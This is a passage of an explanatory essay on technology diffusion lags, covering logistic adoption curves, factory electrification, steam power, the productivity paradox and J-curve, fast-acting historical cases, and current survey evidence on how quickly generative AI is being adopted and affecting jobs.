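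The car helps show what these numbers mean, because Gross and colleagues and Fink and colleagues both date it from 1885. In the WIPO data, cars took 39 years to arrive in the average country. In the United States, the leading country, they took 69 years to reach wide use. The United States seems slower only because the first figure stops at arrival and the second stops much later. The threshold for wide use, 20% of the peak fleet, is also rather strict. Because the American fleet kept growing with population and income, it didn't reach that level until 1954, when cars were already familiar.

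For technologies that are still spreading, the same rule can make the lag look too short. Gross and colleagues had to treat the latest number in use as the peak. If that number later doubles, the 20% mark doubles too, and the technology will turn out to have reached it later. The lag also depends on the starting date. Gross and colleagues count wind power from 1957, while Fink and colleagues count it from a large Danish turbine of 1978, which changes any lag for wind power by 21 years.

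The leading country doesn't always adopt a technology fastest. According to WIPO, genetically modified cotton took about ten years to cover 80% of the relevant cropland in the United States but five in South Africa, partly because South Africa had streamlined its approvals. Neither figure includes the time from discovery to regulatory approval, which averages 16.5 years for genetically modified crops.

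### The logistic curve

Once a technology is on sale, its spread through a population often follows an S-shaped path. The economist Zvi Griliches showed this in 1957 for hybrid corn in the United States. A few farmers tried the new seed, many others copied them once it had proved itself, and the last holdouts came round slowly or not at all. The usual formula for such a path is the *logistic curve*:

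a(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here *a*(*t*) is the share of potential users who have adopted by time *t*. *K* is the ceiling, the share that will eventually adopt. The midpoint *m* is when adoption reaches half the ceiling and is rising fastest. The growth rate *r* sets how steep the curve is, and *e* is the constant, about 2.718.

A common measure of speed is the time adoption takes to go from 10% to 90% of the ceiling. To find it, let *s* be adoption as a fraction of the ceiling, *a*/*K*. Rearranging the formula gives:

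s / (1 − s) = e^(r(t − m)), and therefore t = m + ln(s / (1 − s)) / r

At 10%, *s*/(1 − *s*) is 1/9, so the date is *m* − ln 9 / *r*. At 90% it is 9, so the date is *m* + ln 9 / *r*. Subtracting the first date from the second gives:

time from 10% to 90% = 2 ln 9 / r = ln 81 / r ≈ 4.39 / r

Suppose that 5% of households own a hypothetical device in 1990 and 10% own it in 1992, and that every household will eventually want one. The logarithm of *s*/(1 − *s*) rises from −2.94 to −2.20 in those two years, so *r* is about 0.37 a year. At that rate, ownership will take a little under 12 years to go from 10% to 90%, reaching 90% around the end of 2003.

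The forecast depends heavily on the assumed ceiling. If only 40% of households will ever want the device, the same two observations represent 12.5% and 25% of the ceiling, and *r* comes out at 0.42. The first curve predicts that 69% of households will own the device in 2000, and the second predicts 36%. We can't tell from the early data which is right, because both curves pass exactly through the two points. Anyone who extrapolates from early adoption is therefore assuming a ceiling, whether or not they state it.

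The growth rate has risen over time, at least for household goods. WIPO's *How do new technologies diffuse?*, the opening chapter of its 2026 report, describes a study of 31 electrical products that went on sale in the United States between 1923 and 1996. In the mid-20th century, a product could take more than a decade to go from a few homes to nearly all of them. By the 1980s that time had roughly halved, which on a logistic curve means that *r* had roughly doubled.

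The curve has no starting date, because *a*(*t*) is never exactly zero, however early the date, so it can't be used to predict how long an invention will stay in the laboratory before anyone buys it. Measuring only the rise from 10% to 90% would leave out the 37 years before solar power reached the market. The curve also counts adopters, not how much each of them uses the technology. When economists measure total use instead, such as electricity consumed, the S-shape usually fits badly. Some technologies also spread in several waves, as improved versions replace earlier ones.

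### The technologies that are missing

All of these studies have a selection problem because they include only technologies that succeeded. Gross and colleagues deliberately left out failures, largely because good data existed for products in wide use. Comin and Mestieri started with 104 technologies, kept the 25 with good records in both rich and poor countries, and assumed that these were representative of all the technologies of the period. They say, probably correctly, that no more comprehensive data exist, but a technology that faded after a promising start was unlikely to make the list. One example is supersonic passenger flight. Concorde first flew in 1969, and its airlines retired it in 2003 with no successor.

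So the averages can help a forecaster estimate how long a successful technology will take to spread, but not the chance that a new one will spread at all. Imagine ten inventions, of which six fail and the other four reach wide use after 10, 20, 30 and 40 years. A study of only the successes would report a median of 25 years. Two of the ten inventions reached wide use within that time, so the chance was 20%, not the 50% a reader might infer from the median.

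Even data on successful technologies may leave out the slowest ones. A technology invented in 1980 that won't be adopted until 2040 isn't in any data yet, so the average delay comes out too short.

The historical data also has a bias in the other direction, because records are best for things that governments and industries had reason to count, such as ships, railway freight, steel and tractors. Many of these needed ports, tracks, furnaces or roads before they were much use. Comin and Mestieri's list has no separate entry for software, and its newest technology is the internet. According to WIPO, technologies that can run on equipment people already own spread faster, so the old averages may overstate how long these take to spread.

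## Why some effects took decades and others weeks

An average adoption lag of about forty years doesn't explain what caused the delays, and a forecaster needs to know the cause of an old delay to check whether it is also present in a new case. The electric motor is a useful first case because historians have traced its adoption almost machine by machine. American manufacturers probably first used one to drive machinery in 1883, but their productivity didn't surge until after the First World War.

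### Electric motors in American factories

In an American factory of the early 1880s, a single steam engine or water wheel usually drove every machine. It turned a long shaft that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and then down to the machines. *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (Devine, 1982) describes the drawbacks of this system. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if a different layout would have suited the work better. Some belts ran through holes in the floors, which let fires spread.

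The usual first step was to replace the engine with a motor and keep everything else. At the Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms and another drove 500, both through shafts and belts. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver without having to change anything else inside the building. Other manufacturers adopted group drive, in which each group of machines had a short shaft and its own motor. Most eventually moved to unit drive, with a separate motor on every machine.

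Unit drive, which put a motor on every machine, looked extravagant, and in the 1890s the engineer C. E. Emery called it an "extreme view". Together, the motors often needed five to seven times the capacity of a single motor driving the same machines as a group, because each had to be powerful enough for its own machine's heaviest load. The saving in power hardly mattered, since energy for driving machinery made up only about 0.5% to 3% of production costs.

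The larger savings came from reorganising the work. Without shafts overhead, a manufacturer could arrange machines in the order the work passed between them and build a lighter roof. The chief electrician of the US Government Printing Office reported that individual motors had raised the pressroom's output by 15%. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power. But a manufacturer who only replaced an engine with a motor got few of these benefits.

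The next table uses Devine's figures for the power that drove factory machinery. Water wheels and other engines supplied the remainder.

| Year | Share from electric motors | Share from steam engines | Factory output per hour of work (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 1% | 78% | 127 |
| 1899 | 5% | 81% | 146 |
| 1909 | 25% | 65% | 167 |
| 1919 | 53% | 39% | 187 |
| 1929 | 78% | 16% | 322 |

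Output per hour rose by 47% in the thirty years to 1919 and by 72% in the next ten. Motors already supplied more than half of factory power when this faster growth began. The internet's effect on output, by contrast, appeared before half of American households were online.

The economic historian Paul David made this history famous by comparing it with computers in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). He pointed out that electricity would have looked unimpressive in 1900. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, which recounts his argument, reports that only 3% of homes had electric light by then, although the light bulb was two decades old. David's later paper, *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), reports that the surge of the 1920s was strongly associated with the switch to unit drive.

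David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, likewise attribute the surge to a new kind of factory based on electricity. In a conference version, *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (1999), they report that total factor productivity in manufacturing (output relative to labour and capital combined) grew by less than 1% a year for over a quarter of a century, then by an average of 6% a year from 1919 to 1929.

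Electricity probably doesn't deserve all the credit, because managers were also learning to run much larger businesses. Devine mentions that Henry Ford cut the time it took to turn ore in the mine into a finished car from 14 days to 3.4, partly by buying mines, ships and railways. Motors may have helped, but they don't explain the time saved by owning the supply chain.

Manufacturers with working steam plants had reason to delay. They already had the shafts, and their workers knew how to maintain them. To get the full benefit of electricity, they had to scrap working equipment and learn a new way of arranging production. Some engineers were still defending group drive in 1926, and a few old plants kept turning long shafts with electric motors until the 1960s.

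### Steam and computers

The steam engine took even longer to affect growth, mainly because early engines were inefficient. The engine James Watt patented in 1769 burned 12.5 pounds of coal to deliver one horsepower for an hour, less than half as much as earlier engines but over twice as much as the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century. Steam didn't match water as a source of power in Britain until 1830, according to *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2004), so a mill owner beside a good river had little reason to buy an engine before then.

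Crafts estimated steam's effect with growth accounting, a method that divides the growth in output per worker into two parts:

growth in output per worker = (capital's share of income × growth in capital per worker) + growth in total factor productivity

Stationary steam engines accounted for about 2.2% of British income between 1870 and 1910, while steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year. Multiplying the two gives a contribution of 0.09 percentage points a year. Over the same period, the real cost of running one horsepower for a year fell from £7.90 to £4.00. Crafts calculated that this saved 1.84% of national output by 1910, which added another 0.05 points a year and brought the total for stationary engines to 0.14.

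His estimates for all three uses of steam, in percentage points a year, are:

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Over the 150 years, these contributions add up to about 26 percentage points, and only one of those points came before 1830. The figures leave out indirect benefits, such as factories clustering in cities. Crafts thinks including them would probably make the second half of the nineteenth century look even more important.

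Much of the gain from steam power depended on improvements made after Watt's time. High-pressure engines weren't economical in textile mills until after the invention of the Lancashire boiler in the early 1840s. Early steamships carried so much coal that they had too little room for cargo. Crafts puts the lag from Watt's engine to steam's major impact at about 80 years, but counting from the Lancashire boiler gives only a decade or two. A long lag can therefore mean that the technology was first demonstrated well before it was worth using.

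Computers seemed to be repeating this history in the 1980s. In a July 1987 book review, the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The pattern he described became known as the productivity paradox. Output per hour in American business, excluding farms, grew only 1.36% a year from 1974 to 1990 and 1.54% a year from 1991 to 1995. It then grew 2.43% a year from 1996 to 2001.

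Crafts used estimates by the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel to work out how much of productivity growth was due to computers, software and telecommunications equipment. Their contribution rose from 0.87 percentage points a year in the early 1990s to 1.79 in 1996–2001, enough to account for the whole acceleration. But about two fifths of the increase came from the computer industry getting better at making its own products, and the rest came from other businesses having more equipment to work with. Productivity growth slowed again in the mid-2000s.

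Crafts also doubts that there was much of a paradox, and suggests that the real puzzle is why people expected so much of computers. By the same estimates, computers and related equipment had already contributed 0.68 percentage points a year between 1974 and 1990, which was half of all growth in output per hour and more than steam contributed in any period. Solow couldn't see this in the total because other sources of growth had weakened. Crafts had also found in an earlier paper, *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (2001), that the contribution was already fairly large before 1995.

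David thought that businesses were still at an early stage of adopting computers. Computers supplied 4.9% of the services that American firms got from their equipment in 1985, and 13.8% in 1990. He compared this with the electrification of factories at the beginning of the twentieth century. Many companies were using personal computers to imitate the simple terminals of their old mainframes, which is rather like using an electric motor to turn a factory's old shafts. David acknowledged that productivity figures might instead be weak because enthusiasts had oversold computers or because statisticians were measuring output badly.

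### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson link slow reorganisation to bad measurement in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A company that adopts a general-purpose technology also has to invest in changes such as training its staff and redesigning its procedures. Accountants count the hours employees spend on this work as an input, but mostly don't count the new skills and procedures as an output, so measured productivity falls at first. Later the skills and procedures help to produce more goods. Because accountants mostly didn't count them as capital, measured productivity then rises more than actual productivity.

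Let *Y* be the output that statisticians measure and *X* the inputs they measure. Let *U* be the value of this year's unmeasured investment, and *S* the services that the company gets this year from unmeasured investment in the past. Then:

measured productivity = Y / X

true productivity = (Y + U) / (X + S)

Measured productivity is too low when statistics miss a larger share of output than of inputs, as they usually do in a new technology's early years. It is too high when they miss a larger share of inputs.

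Suppose a company has 100 workers, each of whom makes 10 units of goods a year. It has no other inputs, and a year of one worker's labour counts as 10 units of input. In years 2 and 3 the company takes ten workers off production to redesign its procedures. In year 4 everyone returns to making goods, using the new procedures, and the company makes 1,050 units. The redesign took 200 units of labour, and the company needs 25% of that a year, or 50 units, to cover wear and a normal return.

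| Year | Goods made (Y) | Unmeasured investment (U) | Measured input (X) | Unmeasured input (S) | Measured productivity | True productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1,050 | 0 | 1,000 | 50 | 1.05 | 1.00 |

Measured productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point, forming a rough J on a graph. True productivity never changes, because the extra 50 units are the normal return on the investment. If the company had made 1,155 units in year 4, true productivity would have risen to 1.10, but measured productivity would have been 1.155.

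Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official level. They had adjusted for unmeasured investment related to computer hardware and software, so the estimate depends on how they valued that investment, which no company lists in its accounts.

In the example, customers really do get 100 fewer units of goods in years 2 and 3 and have to wait until year 4 for more, so the J-curve doesn't mean that a hidden boom is already under way. A dip in productivity also isn't always the start of a J-curve, because the measured figures for years 2 and 3 would be the same if the new procedures turned out to be useless. Someone who blames a new technology's disappointing results on the J-curve therefore needs separate evidence that the investment is worth something, such as better results at the companies that reorganised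 first.

### Four effects that came quickly

The benefits of computing took decades to become obvious in national statistics, but sixteen months after Solow's remark, a student disrupted thousands of computers in a single night using only one program and a network. Other technologies have also had large effects within weeks or a few years, and some of those effects were good.

The German physicist Wilhelm Röntgen announced his discovery of X-rays at the end of December 1895. Within weeks John Hall-Edwards, a doctor in Birmingham, had made an X-ray image of a needle in a patient's hand, and in February 1896 a surgeon used one of his images to guide an operation. Many physics laboratories already had the necessary vacuum tubes and electrical coils. A doctor could try X-rays on one patient without reorganising a hospital, and even a blurred picture could show where a needle was. Some people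 suffered burns within months, but the worst harm took longer. Clarence Dally, an assistant of Thomas Edison who had worked with X-rays for years, died of cancer in 1904.

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 and bombed Hiroshima three weeks later, on 6 August. (The Hiroshima bomb was a different design, which had never had a full test. The tested design destroyed much of Nagasaki on 9 August.) One government could make the decision, its aircraft and crews were ready, and the people of Hiroshima could not stop it. But physicists had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the government had since spent about $2 billion, much of it on huge new plants to make the explosive material. The government made nearly all the complementary investment before the test.

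Thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness, went on sale in West Germany in October 1957. It damaged roughly 10,000 babies worldwide before its manufacturer withdrew it from the West German market in November 1961. Pharmacies could sell the drug immediately, and the harm began with the first women who took it early in pregnancy, so doctors needed much of those four years to recognise what was happening. American pharmacies could have sold it just as quickly, but Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve it without better evidence of its safety. Few American babies were affected, mostly through samples given to doctors.

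On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It guessed passwords and exploited flaws in common software. Overnight it spread across a network that engineers had spent 19 years building. By the next day it had reached perhaps 6,000 machines, about a tenth of those on the internet, although this widely repeated figure was only a rough guess. Morris had made a mistake that worsened the damage, because the worm kept copying itself to machines that already had it until they became extremely slow. System administrators had to work out what it was before they could stop it.

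### Five questions about a new capability

The slow and fast cases suggest five questions to ask about any announced effect. "Actor" here means a person, a company or a government.

| Question | Answer that suggests a short lag | A fast case | A slow case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can one actor cause the effect alone? | Yes | Morris released the worm by himself | Higher national productivity required changes at thousands of factories |
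| Does it need new buildings, skills or rules? | No | Laboratories already had X-ray equipment | Unit drive needed a new factory layout |
| Does a distribution network already exist? | Yes | Pharmacies could sell thalidomide at once | British railways needed about 7,000 miles of track by the early 1850s |
| Does anyone gain by resisting it? | No, or they have no power to | The people of Hiroshima couldn't stop the bomb | Factory owners could keep the steam plants they had paid for |
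| Can errors be tolerated? | Yes | Morris's worm spread despite his mistake | Lancashire mills needed steadier power than Cornwall's fuel-saving engines could offer |

One serious obstacle can delay an effect for years even if everything else is in place, as Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide showed, so it would be a mistake just to count the favourable answers. But an obstacle only matters if the effect can't happen without getting past it.

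The five questions apply only once a technology works well enough to be worth using, and steam didn't yet for most purposes in 1769. They also don't cover the time that harm takes to appear in the human body. A doctor in 1896 could have answered all five correctly without knowing how long a cancer caused by X-rays takes to appear.

A technology's benefits and harms can take very different amounts of time to appear. Suppose a company starts selling a program that can hold a phone conversation in anyone's voice after hearing a few seconds of it. One commentator predicts that insurance companies will soon use it to answer most of their customers' calls, and another predicts that criminals will soon use it to cheat 1,000 people by posing as a relative in trouble.

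A single gang could do all the harm, even if 99 calls in 100 fail. It would then need to make 100,000 calls, but the program can make many at once. The gang needs telephone numbers, recordings of people's voices and a way to collect the money, but not anyone's approval. Banks are the main obstacle, because they may have to refund the victims and can delay suspicious payments. If they already do this well, the fraud could take much longer than the other answers suggest.

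The benefit depends on many insurers, each of which has to connect the program to its records, decide what the program may promise and retrain staff to handle the calls it can't. Call-centre workers have a good reason to object. Insurers also can't tolerate as many mistakes as a gang can, because wrongly telling even one customer in a hundred that she has cover would cause a great many disputes. Both uses rely on the existing telephone network, so that doesn't distinguish them. The answers suggest that the fraud would take months and the insurers' use would take years.

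Whether an effect is good or bad doesn't explain this difference. Someone losing her voice to an illness could, within days, use the program to keep speaking in her own voice. A general loss of trust in the telephone might take years, because millions of people would have to change their habits.

### Would anyone have known at the time?

Fast cases are easy to find in hindsight. X-rays and the Morris worm are famous partly because they took effect so quickly, while hundreds of other demonstrations may have looked just as promising and led to nothing. Choosing cases this way could make almost any new technology look urgent.

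The four fast cases were hand-picked, so we can't use them to estimate whether one effect in ten comes quickly or one in a thousand. They do disprove the claim that large effects always take decades, since one counterexample is enough. Steam and electricity were also hand-picked, so they don't show that an 80-year wait is typical.

Some people could have answered the five questions before the event, so hindsight matters less here. In January 1896 physicists knew who owned the right tubes and coils, and by 1988 system administrators knew that their machines were connected and ran much of the same software. American officials could have answered all five questions about the atomic bomb, but the July test was secret, so an outside forecaster wouldn't have known to ask them.

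Alexander Fleming published his discovery of penicillin in 1929, but manufacturers had to learn to grow the mould in large tanks before they could supply the Allied armies in quantity in 1944. When doctors in Oxford gave the drug to a policeman named Albert Alexander in February 1941, he improved until the supply ran out, and then he died. A forecaster in 1929 might well have missed this delay, because doctors and pharmacies were ready, no powerful group had a reason to resist, and one doctor could in principle treat one patient. The forecaster could have avoided the mistake by asking whether anybody knew how to make enough for even one patient. The question about new buildings and skills therefore has to cover making a product as well as using it.

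Still, five questions drawn from seven cases are bound to fit those seven fairly well. To test the questions properly, researchers would take a random sample of old demonstrations, including ones that led to nothing, and have people who didn't know the outcomes answer the questions using documents from the time. They would then compare the answers with the actual lags. Without such a test, the questions are better for choosing which past cases resemble a new one than for producing a probability directly.

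## Is AI spreading faster than earlier technologies?

More Americans adopted generative AI in its first three years as a consumer product than adopted the personal computer or the internet over the same length of time, yet its measured effect on output and jobs is still small. Both facts fit the five questions, because one person can start using a chatbot on a phone she already owns, while a company has to change the way it works. People often quote a figure for one kind of use as if it measured another, so it helps to look at people, firms, working hours and effects separately.

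### People

By early December 2026, ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to OpenAI figures in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. That is about one user for every seven people on Earth. In February, it had 900 million. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026) reports that the app took three years to reach a billion monthly users, while Google Maps, TikTok, Instagram and YouTube each took five to eight. ChatGPT still approached a billion weekly users about seven months later than OpenAI had first projected.

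Rival companies count users over different periods. Google claims a billion monthly users for its Gemini app, but TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* points out that monthly and weekly counts aren't comparable. Someone who opens an app once a month is included in every monthly count but only about one in four weekly counts.

Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such comparisons for other reasons. They criticised a popular chart that showed ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months, far sooner than Facebook or Instagram. Social networks start slowly because they are of little use until people's friends join, and two months is only long enough to count people who tried ChatGPT out of curiosity. A year later, they noted, ChatGPT had apparently grown only to 200 million users. That number has since grown sixfold, but the objection to the chart still holds.

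The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who survey working-age Americans, offer a better comparison. They found that about 55% used generative AI in August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release. By their estimates, about 20% used a personal computer three years after IBM launched its PC in 1981, and about 30% used the internet three years after it opened to commercial traffic in 1995. Price explains part of the difference, because PCs were expensive and ChatGPT has a free version. The choice of starting date also matters, as it did for the internet, because language models existed for several years before ChatGPT.

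People can also use a chatbot without using its best features. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. Use rose sharply after OpenAI released GPT-5, which switches to a thinking model automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the low initial use as evidence of slow diffusion, but the later rise suggests that a company can sometimes remove a delay by redesigning the product, without waiting for users to learn anything.

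### Firms

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses about AI. Until November 2025 it asked whether they had used AI "in producing goods and services" in the past two weeks. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* weighted the answers by employment and found 11% usage, slightly lower than before. The bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis (2026), in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, reports that the share of firms answering yes to this broader question rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. Much of the difference between the 11% and the 22% comes from the new wording, and the 11% gives more weight to large employers, so the two figures don't show that adoption doubled in less than a year.

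Figures from other surveys vary widely. The Indian Express' *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much* cites a Gallup poll of employees. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない* (2026) describes a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publication that surveyed executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports on a survey of people who had taken a Goldman Sachs course for small businesses.

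| Survey | What counts as adoption | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, old question | AI used in producing goods and services, weighted by employment | Autumn 2025 | 11% |
| Census Bureau, new question | AI used in any business function | Mid-2026 | 22% |
| Gallup | Employees who say their workplace has integrated AI | Late 2025 | 38% |
| NBER | Any AI technology, including older machine learning | Winter 2025–26 | 69% |
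| Goldman Sachs | Any use by businesses whose owners took the course | August 2026 | 86% |

The Census figure is the best for tracking American firms in general, because the Goldman Sachs survey covered people who had signed up for a business course, and they are probably keener than most to try new tools. But the survey also gives a rough measure of the gap between early use and adaptation, since 86% of the businesses used AI and only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations.

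### Working hours

The executives in the NBER survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 28% never used it. According to figures that Mint cites from Bick and colleagues, the share of working-age American adults who used generative AI at work every day rose only slightly, from 12.1% in August 2024 to 12.6% in August 2025.

The same researchers estimated that the share of all American working hours in which people use generative AI rose from 4.1% in November 2024 to 5.7% in August 2025. The two results are compatible if most of the growth came from people who use AI only on some days, or from daily users who began using it for longer. The median expert on the LEAP panel predicts that the share will reach 18% in 2030, which would require growth of about 24% a year. The share grew faster than that between the two surveys, but nine months is a short period to extrapolate from.

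### Output and jobs

In the NBER survey, 89% of executives reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90% reported no effect on employment. The average gain in sales per employee was 0.29%. For the next three years, executives predicted an average productivity rise of 1.4% and a 0.7% cut in jobs. But 60% still expected no effect on productivity, so the predicted average gain comes from a minority of respondents. Klement on Investing's *High hopes* compares the survey to a Rorschach test, since optimists can point to rising adoption and sceptics to three years of almost no effect.

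Executives may not know what AI has done to their own firms, so studies that use pay records are more convincing. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that seemed especially exposed to chatbots, including software developers, journalists and teachers. They linked the answers to official records and compared changes in earnings and hours between workers who had adopted chatbots and those who hadn't. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time, but the study found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and it could rule out an average effect larger than about 1%.

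Young Americans may be faring worse. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen use records from ADP, which runs payroll for millions of workers. In their August 2026 update, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, although they found no widespread displacement of workers. This and the Danish result could both be true, because comparing workers who use chatbots with workers who don't would miss graduates who weren't hired.

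Remote work is a competing explanation. The jobs most exposed to AI are mostly desk jobs, which people can also do from home. Beginners are harder to train remotely, so firms that kept remote work after the pandemic might have hired fewer of them even without ChatGPT. In the first version of their study, in 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found a gap after excluding occupations suited to remote work. This suggests that remote work isn't the whole explanation, though it could account for part of the 19%.

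Large companies have more to spend on reorganisation, so AI might be expected to affect their profits first. In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey (2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents (systems that carry out a series of steps by themselves), up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms in the survey reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. The figures are self-reported, and "any effect" is a low bar, which makes the lack of growth more striking.

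### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow impact

These figures are close to what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they expect transformative economic effects to take decades, and their later guide clarifies that they expect this even if AI capabilities keep improving rapidly. Neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should therefore make their view more or less convincing.

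They give several reasons besides the time that people and organisations need to adapt. Some changes need new laws or agreement among many parties, which may never come. American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although its drawbacks are well known. In law and scientific research, competitors may use AI mainly to outdo one another. Lawyers on both sides of a case, for example, could produce more documents without anyone being better off.

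They also find that AI usually speeds up parts of a job that weren't holding it back, because earlier software had already made those parts quick. A simple formula shows why this matters. If AI can do a share *s* of a job, and does that share *k* times as fast as a person, then:

new time ÷ old time = (1 − s) + s / k

Narayanan estimates that writing code was about a third of a software engineer's job. If AI writes it ten times as fast, the whole job takes 70% as long as before. If AI writes it a thousand times as fast, the job still takes 67% as long, because people are still doing the other two thirds. Increasing the share of the job that AI can do saves far more time. If AI could do 90% of the job at only ten times human speed, the job would take 19% as long.

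The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, but Prospect reported in 2025 that the clinic employed 55% more radiologists than nine years earlier. This is only one hospital group, and demand for scans may have grown for other reasons.

The argument that AI's impact will be slow applies to the economy but not to every kind of harm. In a 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. On misuse, they argue instead that society can strengthen its defences. Someone can therefore accept their view of jobs but reject their view of risk, as Derek Thompson does.

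### Three replies

AI reaches people over existing networks, so a company can release a new model to all its users at once. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that this has removed one delay, but they think it has sped up diffusion only slightly and mainly makes adoption feel faster. In the 1990s people had years to get used to the internet before they could afford a computer, whereas now they have to decide whether to use each new tool as soon as they hear of it.

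*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from AI Futures Project, the group behind the rapid-progress scenario *AI 2027*, disputes the idea that caution will hold adoption back for decades, because people in risky occupations already use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that much of this use is mundane. Most American doctors use AI, but that includes transcribing dictated notes, and the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Those figures are now old, and the argument needs newer ones.

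A more serious challenge is that AI may do some of the complementary work itself, by writing training material, connecting old databases and redesigning procedures. That would raise *s* as well as *k* in the formula.

So far the evidence is thin. In May 2026 Google claimed that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt, for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues found that the prompt was many thousands of lines long, and that Google hadn't explained how much effort went into it or whether the agents had copied existing code. They accepted that agents can now work for very long periods on certain tasks without getting stuck. Such agents may take over more of the specifying and checking, but a company would still need permission from its regulator and agreement among its managers, and neither depends mainly on how much labour is available.

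AI may also speed up its own development, making both *s* and *k* rise much faster than before. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a better design can't remove limits outside the system, such as laws or the time an experiment takes. They also doubt that AI is close to improving itself without people. One of their 2026 essays, listed in Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance*, reports early evidence from two case studies. AI agents did all the engineering on unpublished machine learning research questions, but the researchers who posed them rejected both results.

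Two cases are very few, and the agents' engineering would have been remarkable not long ago. Self-improvement would also prove Narayanan and Kapoor wrong about the pace if it removed enough external limits, even if others remained. For example, it might produce systems so useful that governments and companies hurried to change their rules. The employment data from 2026 can't show whether that will happen. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but objects that effects may arrive gradually only at first. Slow early growth is consistent with both views, because any S-shaped curve starts slowly.

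### The forecasting prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions that can be tested sooner. The first was that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams with simple automated tools. They think good forecasters are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict from the available information, so extra computing power can't give AI the kind of lead it has in chess.

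In February 2026, Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting competitions, reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI but projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found no statistically significant difference between AI systems and skilled human forecasters on its own set of questions. On 5 September, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, and other AI systems came second and fifth. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

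The Cup is an imperfect test of the prediction. It included questions about oil prices and a hantavirus outbreak as well as politics, its questions covered only four months, and its human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies in the competition, calls such victories "more like exhibition results". Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* holds that AI now equals or beats top human performance on standard questions. But experts told its author that AI was still worse than the best superforecasters at conditional questions, such as what would happen to the economy if a given party won an election.

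The prediction has therefore held so far, but by a much smaller margin than a year ago. If people are near the limit of what is predictable, AI should match them and then stop improving; otherwise, it should overtake them. The tie that the Forecasting Research Institute found is consistent with both theories, so the next year or two will be more informative. The prediction also needs a numerical threshold for "meaningfully", because otherwise both sides would claim victory if AI had a narrow but consistent lead.

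AI forecasts could have a large effect even if they never become more accurate than the best human forecasts. A forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the AI company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

### The persuasion prediction

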